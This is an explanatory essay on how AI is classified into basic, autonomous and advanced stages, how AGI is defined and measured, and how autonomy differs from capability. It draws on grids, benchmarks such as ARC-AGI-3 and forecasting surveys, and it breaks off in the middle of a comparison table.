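# From Basic to Autonomous to Advanced AI, and Why Its Capabilities Are Hard to Forecast

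## Basic, autonomous and advanced AI: the three stages

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. People who write about its future often divide its development into three stages. Basic AI performs a bounded task when someone asks for it and does not choose further actions. Autonomous AI takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human involvement between them. Advanced AI matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about where advanced AI begins, and its most common name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has several competing definitions.

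### One fault in a program

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges a customer twice. A basic system for this problem is a code checker. When a programmer runs it, it marks a line where the payment step could run twice. The programmer still has to judge whether the warning matters, write a fix and test it.

An autonomous system can start from the customer's complaint. It searches the code for the cause, reproduces the double charge, changes the program and runs the tests. If a test fails, it processes the error message and tries another change. Such a system is usually called an agent, which means an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Some developers already work this way. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts a coding agent five times a day, with nobody at the keyboard, to work on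 eight software projects. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs code that fails automatic checks and adds features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews the proposed changes and merges them.

An advanced system would also make the decisions around the repair. It might conclude that the shop should replace its payment code, choose the replacement, then build and run it, all at least as well as a skilled team. Because the definition covers most cognitive work, the system would have to be as good at the shop's contracts and accounts as at its software.

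Coding agents can already do part of what advanced AI would do. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Hu (2026) ran them through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. In one run of more than 70 rounds over several days, they produced a playable first-person-shooter game with a storyline and sound, without human intervention during development. But these agents start from a set of requirements, whereas advanced AI would also decide what is worth building.

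The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. The agent differs from the code checker mainly in how much supervision it needs, while the advanced system differs from the agent mainly in skill and breadth. A system can change in either of these ways without the other, so the stages may not have to arrive in this order.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

The terms basic, autonomous and advanced are a loose description of AI's stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities. The best-known alternative progresses from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence.

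*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, general AI as one that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and superintelligence as one that surpasses people in virtually all domains and may set its own goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms but places general AI at roughly the level of an average human over multiple tasks, a much lower standard than skilled performance across most cognitive work. It also includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence.

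The two schemes only partly overlap. Advanced AI takes in both general AI and superintelligence. Basic AI resembles narrow AI, but a chatbot that answers one question about tax law and the next about chemistry is basic in the sense that it waits for each request, and it is hardly narrow. Autonomous AI has no rung of its own, because the ladder sorts systems by the range of their tasks and how well they perform them. (Researchers have built finer instruments for each of these properties, including a grid of performance against generality and several scales of autonomy.)

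People also disagree about which stage today's systems have reached. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class current systems, including ChatGPT, as narrow, while others argue that current models have already passed that level. The majority view is hard to reconcile with a definition of narrow AI as AI that performs a single function. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. Scores varied by domain, with high marks in mathematics and reading but low ones in long-term memory storage. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether general AI has arrived, so a clear forecast of its arrival needs a clear definition of the term.

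### From rules to agents

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal. They conjectured that people could in principle describe any feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Much early work tried to write such descriptions as rules. A medical diagnosis program, for instance, might contain hundreds of rules linking symptoms and test results to diseases. Such programs could be useful in cases their programmers had foreseen, but they generalised poorly to others.

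Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with training. Developers show a system many examples, and an algorithm adjusts numbers inside the system, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. After enough adjustments the errors shrink, and the system can handle examples that were not in the training data. Most modern systems are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Developers do not write the resulting skills into the system, which is one reason they cannot easily tell what a new model will be able to do.

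For a long time, each trained system did one job. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) gives the example of software that detects the onset of strokes, which qualified for reimbursement in 2020 under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. A hospital that wanted to detect something quite different needed a different model.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To use Stanford's example, "thank you" is far more common than "thank zebras", so a model drafting a note to a colleague will write "thank you". A single model trained this way can summarise a report, translate it and write computer code. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can confirm as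 correct.

All this takes a great deal of compute, the calculation used to train or run a system. According to estimates collected by Stanford University, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words, using about 25,000 specialised chips for about 100 days. Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by having it generate intermediate steps before it answers. Systems that do this, called reasoning systems, brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

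Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it act. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

Agents used to get stuck often. Stanford's review, written in September 2025, described agents that lost sight of the original goal or repeated the same action without progress. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. They also listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, a limit that AI passed before the end of the year.

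### Where things stand in December 2026

The clearest example of long unsupervised work comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had been trying since then to formalise the proof, which means rewriting every step, however obvious, so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's Claude model finished formalising it in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

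The agents used a shared map of statements still to prove to choose what to attempt next. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and Lean verified the proofs. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded only after the team moved it to a platform built around the shared map.

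The agents also underestimated how fast they could work. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur, but they proved the last part of it that evening.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had £1 million and five years for a project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code, checked it with a separate program and found that it held up. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean, Buzzard argues that the result shows how much existing mathematics machines can now formalise. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from it, since the agents followed a published account of a proof that almost everyone already trusted. Anthropic similarly distinguishes this verification work from recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics.

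The Fermat run was autonomous by any ordinary standard. It does not establish that the AI was advanced, because people chose the goal and Lean could conclusively check every step. Most cognitive work can't be checked this way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

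Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Models with high scores do not always do as well at real work, partly because some have trained on the test questions and partly because real tasks are messier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

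*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Advanced AI is therefore getting closer, but it is becoming harder to tell how far away it is.

### What a forecast states

Nobody can say for certain when advanced AI will arrive, so careful forecasters give probabilities, such as a 10% chance that a defined event happens by a certain year. One outcome rarely shows whether such a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives 10% to many events, about one in ten should happen. If half of them happen, the forecaster has badly underestimated the likelihood of change.

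Forecasts of AI usually spread the probability over many years. The median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, which may not even be the most likely one. In a large 2023 survey of computer scientists, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at all cognitive and physical tasks by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the median date, 2047, would leave out the 10% chance of arrival within four years of the survey.

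"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group whose members each name one date. It helps to check which meaning a headline figure uses and what event it concerns. On Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from its users, the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062 when users answered in 2020. By April 2026 it was 2032, so in six years the expected wait had fallen from 42 years to about six. The survey's median was later, at 2047, but the survey was earlier and used a harder test that included all physical work, so the two groups may not disagree about the technology.

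A thirty-year shift in the expected date is large enough to change what a government or a company should do now. The first question is how well anyone can foresee the next stage of AI from measurements and expert judgement. Even with a correct date, we would not know how advanced AI will affect the economy, security and daily life. No one has observed those effects, so estimates have to start from other evidence, most obviously the technologies closest to advanced AI. The second question is how well that evidence can support an estimate of impact, and whether there is any other way to make one.

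## Capability: what separates a basic system from an advanced one

A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It has two parts, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at a given level of performance. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division but can do little else, while a schoolchild can do thousands of things moderately well. An advanced system would perform at a high level across a wide range of tasks.

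### The "Levels of AGI" grid

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) classifies AI systems by performance and generality in a grid called "Levels of AGI". The rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
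|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
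| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It does so better than the world's top scientists, which puts it at level 5 in the narrow column. The chess engine Stockfish belongs in the same cell, one level above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The ChatGPT of September 2023 is at level 1 in the general column. It could already write short essays and simple code at level 2, but it was still at level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. AlphaFold is four levels above the chatbot, yet no improvement at predicting proteins would move it into the general column. (The same paper rates autonomy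 on a separate scale.)

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. Because the comparison group changes with the task, level 2 is much harder to reach in protein chemistry, where the median practitioner is a professional scientist, than in essay writing, where the median writer is an ordinary literate adult.

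In the general column, a system reaches a level if it scores at or above that level's percentile threshold, *t*, on at least a share *q* of all cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues fix *t* for each level, but they leave open which tasks count and how large *q* should be. They require this performance on "most" tasks in one place, and in another they expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100%.

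The choice of *q* can affect a system's rating more than its abilities do. Suppose the list has ten tasks, and a model is at the 99th percentile on six, the 60th on two and the 30th on two. If *q* is 60%, the model is rated Exceptional. If *q* is 80%, it is Competent, and if *q* is 90%, it is only Emerging.

The best models of late 2026 have roughly this profile. They have solved mathematical problems that professionals had tried and failed to solve, but none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on ordinary office work met its standard for employees. Because Epoch AI selects its staff, that standard may well be higher than what the median skilled adult can do, so the result does not settle whether the models reach the median. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agents still failed roughly one attempt in three, but we cannot convert that rate into a percentile without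 knowing how often skilled people fail at the same tasks. The evidence places these models above Emerging. Whether any of them is a Competent AGI depends on the list of tasks and the value of *q*, and Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed neither.

### What people have meant by advanced AI

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, recounts how "general" was added to "artificial intelligence". In 2001, some researchers planning a book wanted a name for the field's original ambition, because people were by then using "artificial intelligence" for everything from chess programs to spam filters. They rejected "Real AI", and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Around 2005 they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human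 brain in complexity and speed and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

The vocabulary has grown a great deal since. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four families:

- **Form.** These definitions describe the system itself. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", for example, is a program that really has a mind.
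- **Pathway.** These describe how developers might arrive at the system, for instance by building an AI that improves its own design.
- **Societal change.** These start from the effects. "Transformative AI" would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- **Dangerous capability.** These single out an ability that creates a serious risk, such as designing a virus that could cause a pandemic.

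Maas argues that the right definition depends on whether someone wants to build advanced AI, study its effects or regulate it. Lawmakers have particular reason to be careful, since a poor definition can stay in law after the facts behind it have changed. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. A law that defined advanced AI by a score on a particular benchmark could become outdated in the same way.

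### Work, expertise, learning and research

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy as well as capability, so a highly capable system that acted only on request would not qualify. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what a system can do, but they point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also object that a system may be capable of valuable work but never do it, for legal or social reasons.

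Other economic definitions measure money directly. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, lists thresholds of $100 billion in profit and 10% growth in world GDP. Profit is a weak test, though, because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the iPhone as an example.

A second approach compares AI with professionals, and the standard depends on whether they are typical or outstanding. The Competent level in the DeepMind grid requires AI to match the median skilled adult. METR sets a higher standard, requiring AI to do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last for months. A system might handle any week's work as well as the average accountant, lawyer or engineer but fail on longer projects. It might be a Competent AGI, but it would not be an AGI in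 METR's sense.

One can also measure capability by how quickly a system learns, rather than by how much it can already do. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that knew the contents of every textbook but needed a thousand examples to learn a new card game would not meet this definition, however useful it was.

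A definition can also cover a single kind of work. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if, without human input, it carries out all of AI research and development and produces markedly better AI. They treat this as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI. Such a system might design better AI models but be unable to follow a film, so it could have enormous consequences without being general. METR judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached this milestone.

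### A score for ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with a measurement. They define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Their test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each broad ability into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tests from human psychology to measure them. A system with a total score of 100% counts as AGI.

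| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
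| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. It gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues regard memory storage as perhaps the most serious obstacle, because a system that can't keep new information has to relearn the context every time.

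Developers can partly hide such a weakness. If a model has no lasting memory, they can put everything it needs, such as all the code in a project, into a very long input. If a model invents facts, they can connect it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The word "illusion" is fair if the aim is to copy the human mind, but less so if it is to predict what work a system can do. An employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a contract or looks it up, as long as the method still works after several months on the job.

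In August 2026, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their method doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, so anyone could assess a newer model by hand, but different assessors might well arrive at different totals.

The total also depends on the weights. If GPT-5's three best domains counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74% instead of 57%. Adding the domains together lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a simple sum can mislead, for example when a system scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores.

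A deeper objection, which changing the weights would not answer, is that AI abilities may not group together as human abilities do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists used such patterns to work out which abilities belong together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the resulting theory can help testers choose a varied set of tasks, but that its usefulness for this does not show that the same groupings hold in AI. A high mark in mathematics is some evidence that a person is good at planning, but in a language model it may be evidence of little beyond mathematics.

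*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) warns that developers can train a system for each part of an IQ test without making it more generally able. Training data is also now so vast that it is hard to tell whether a system has already seen similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions and use new ones. This reduces the risk that a system has seen the questions before, but it cannot show that the system's abilities carry over to other tasks.

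*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify whether giving good answers on request is enough to meet it. If it is, a system could score 100% and still be basic in the sense that it never acts on its own initiative.

### Hard mathematics and easy puzzles

The ten-domain score is low mainly because AI is uneven, which researchers often call "jagged". ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is an unusually clear example. Its simple two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and found that the models often understood the immediate effect of a move but inferred the wrong rules for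 the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who could prove the conjecture would have no trouble with ARC-AGI-3, so a definition that assumes human patterns of ability would lead us to overestimate or underestimate the model.

Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed long histories to fit into its input. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

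Five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which closed much of the remaining gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

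Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Constantin also notes that with the better harness, which lets a model remember its own reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but 99.9% is the relevant figure for what Astra can do under suitable conditions, since letting a model remember its own reasoning is a reasonable condition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with such a harness by December.

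The episode gives both sides of the argument reason to be cautious. In July, a sceptic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as a simple task that showed how far AI was from generality, but by September that evidence was out of date. AI's abilities were still uneven, however, despite its success on the puzzles. Huxiu reports that after each task Astra discards the shorthand it invented, so it can't build on it in the next one. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved requests for leave without question, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

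The definitions can classify a system with uneven abilities differently. For example, a model that proves new theorems but can't remember yesterday's conversation could score 90% on the ten-domain test if it did everything else well. Its level on the DeepMind grid would depend on how many tasks require lasting memory. An economic definition would exclude it if most jobs need such memory and developers found no good workaround. It might still qualify as Recursive AI if research agents could keep adequate written notes.

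### Has AI already crossed a threshold?

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, a less definite claim than the headline. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so the claim had less legal and financial weight than it would have had earlier.

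The case that AI has crossed some thresholds is stronger under older definitions. Models pass some versions of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's written replies from a human's. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable, but that objection has weakened somewhat as reliability has improved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, once proposed five tasks as a test for AGI. One was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form, which Claude agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which remains much harder. Stanford HAI found that robots still struggle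 in unstructured surroundings.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. Marcus's main question was how robust the model's new abilities are. Marcus expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work. OpenAI's figures don't settle this question. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the launch announcement gave a 72.6% score on a test of computer use but no score on GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is much closer to the charter's definition of AGI than a puzzle game is.

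Huxiu objects to the claim more generally, arguing that people would have stopped debating whether AI had reached AGI if it had. This is unconvincing, because much of the debate is about what "AGI" means. The table shows how this one model compares with several definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of tasks, with no fixed standard of performance | Meets it, as chatbots did in 2023 |
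| OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity | Potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Meets it, according to OpenAI |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Meets it on the puzzles; other skills remain open |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks | Depends on the tasks and the share required |
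| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| METR | Expert-level automation of most non-physical work, including months-long projects | Not shown |

Astra is thus advanced in the security risk it poses and perhaps in its ability to learn puzzles, but nobody has shown that it matches skilled people across most cognitive work. A government worried about cyberattacks should act on the security risk without waiting for evidence of that broader ability.

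People would still disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they agreed on how to define it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that different definitions explain part of the disagreement. In one survey, two definitions produced median dates 69 years apart. But the paper also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

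## Autonomy: a stage of development or a choice of design

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale. This difference affects forecasts. If developers must build autonomous AI before they can build advanced AI, the spread of agents is a sign that advanced AI is getting closer. If autonomy is a design choice, the same spread may show only that people have become more willing to leave AI systems unsupervised.

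### The SAE scale for cars

The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. At level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but the driver has to take over when it signals. At level 4 the car is still limited to certain conditions, but no one has to take over because it can bring itself to a safe stop. At level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a person could drive.

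These levels describe how a person and a car divide the driving and are a poor guide to how much the car can do. A level 4 taxi may work in only one city, while a level 2 car can go almost anywhere as long as its driver pays attention. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they designed the system to do. SAE also cautioned in 2014 that the numbering did not imply the order in which the levels would reach the market, and some companies did skip level 3 to work directly on driverless cars.

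### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees a ladder of their own, which did imply an order. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels from a company document:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
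5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

The original report, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, describes two of the levels in more detail. A Reasoner would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools, and an Agent would spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI's executives believed the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They considered the list a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments.

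It was unclear where AGI belonged on this ladder. Axios called the list five levels of AGI, while Bloomberg called it a series of steps towards AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked in the headline where AGI was. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence, and that even a Reasoner might qualify if it thought like a person but much faster.

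The order of the levels has matched later developments fairly well. Chatbots came first, then systems that reason before answering, then agents that work for days. But the levels mix capability with autonomy. Chatbots, Reasoners and Innovators differ in what they can do, whereas an Agent differs from a Reasoner mainly in how long it acts alone. AlphaFold was helping biologists make discoveries before ChatGPT existed, although it could neither hold a conversation nor act for days. The AI that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss had the role of a level 5 system without the ability to fill it.

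### Capability as a key: the DeepMind table

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind admired the SAE scale but separated autonomy from capability. Their table lists six levels of autonomy, and for each they estimate which level on their grid of performance and generality would probably make it practical.

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Example in 2023 | Capability that would probably suffice |
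|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Nothing; a person does all the work | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | Minor sub-tasks, under a person's full control | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | Substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | An equal share of the work, including setting goals | Practice partner for a chess player | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
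| 4: Expert | Leads, while a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Personal assistant, which did not yet exist | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" autonomy but does not determine it. A system that is good enough for level 4 can also work at level 1, and people may have good reasons to keep it there. For instance, even if fully self-driving cars become common, learners and examiners will still need cars that a person has to drive. Drivers may also want to drive for pleasure, or because bad weather has obscured the sensors.

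The estimates in the last column have held up less well than the principle. They suggest that full autonomy would not be possible before Exceptional AGI. Yet the Claude agents in the Fermat project worked almost unaided, and nobody has shown that such models are even Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues sensibly allowed for this possibility, since a general system may be much stronger in some areas than others and could work autonomously where it is strong. But this means that a system's overall level of AGI is weak evidence of how autonomously it can do a particular job.

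Their level 5 also requires that a fully autonomous agent act as people intend without constant oversight and know when to consult them. An agent skilled enough to work alone could therefore still be unfit to do so because of how it behaves.

### Autonomy as a decision: the user's five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a developer's choice. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they describe the same agent at every level. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

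At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes a line of code when the user wants help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time. Feng and colleagues put Operator, OpenAI's 2025 web-browsing agent, at level 2.

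At level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks which areas to explore further. The user can comment or pause the agent but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it needs something such as a password or permission for an important action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch a log of the agent's activity and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

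Feng and colleagues see few good uses for level 5, since small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. It might be justified in a closed simulation, or where the information is so complex that people would add more mistakes than they removed. At level 4, people who receive many requests for approval may grant them without reading them, and the agent is then at level 5 in practice.

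The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on what actions an agent can take. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. Another program might have access to email, a bank account and the web but ask permission before every step, so it has much more agency and less autonomy. Developers can limit either one to reduce risk.

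To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each one operates. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting. The test begins with the agent working alone. If it fails, a person gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the least help it needs determines its level.

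This test does not quite fit the definition, because its result can depend on an agent's ability as well as its design. An agent built to stop and wait for approval would fail the first round, but so would an agent built to run alone if it was too weak to finish the task. Both might end up at level 4. A regulator would want to know the reason, because a better model would change only the weak agent's result.

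### Four systems on two axes

If autonomy and capability are separate dimensions, some systems should be high on one and low on the other. The comparison below covers two systems that are rarely discussed as stages of AI and two that often are.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | High; it can run for years | Sets the temperature |
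| AlphaFold | Superhuman at one task | Low | Chooses the protein and decides what to do with the result |
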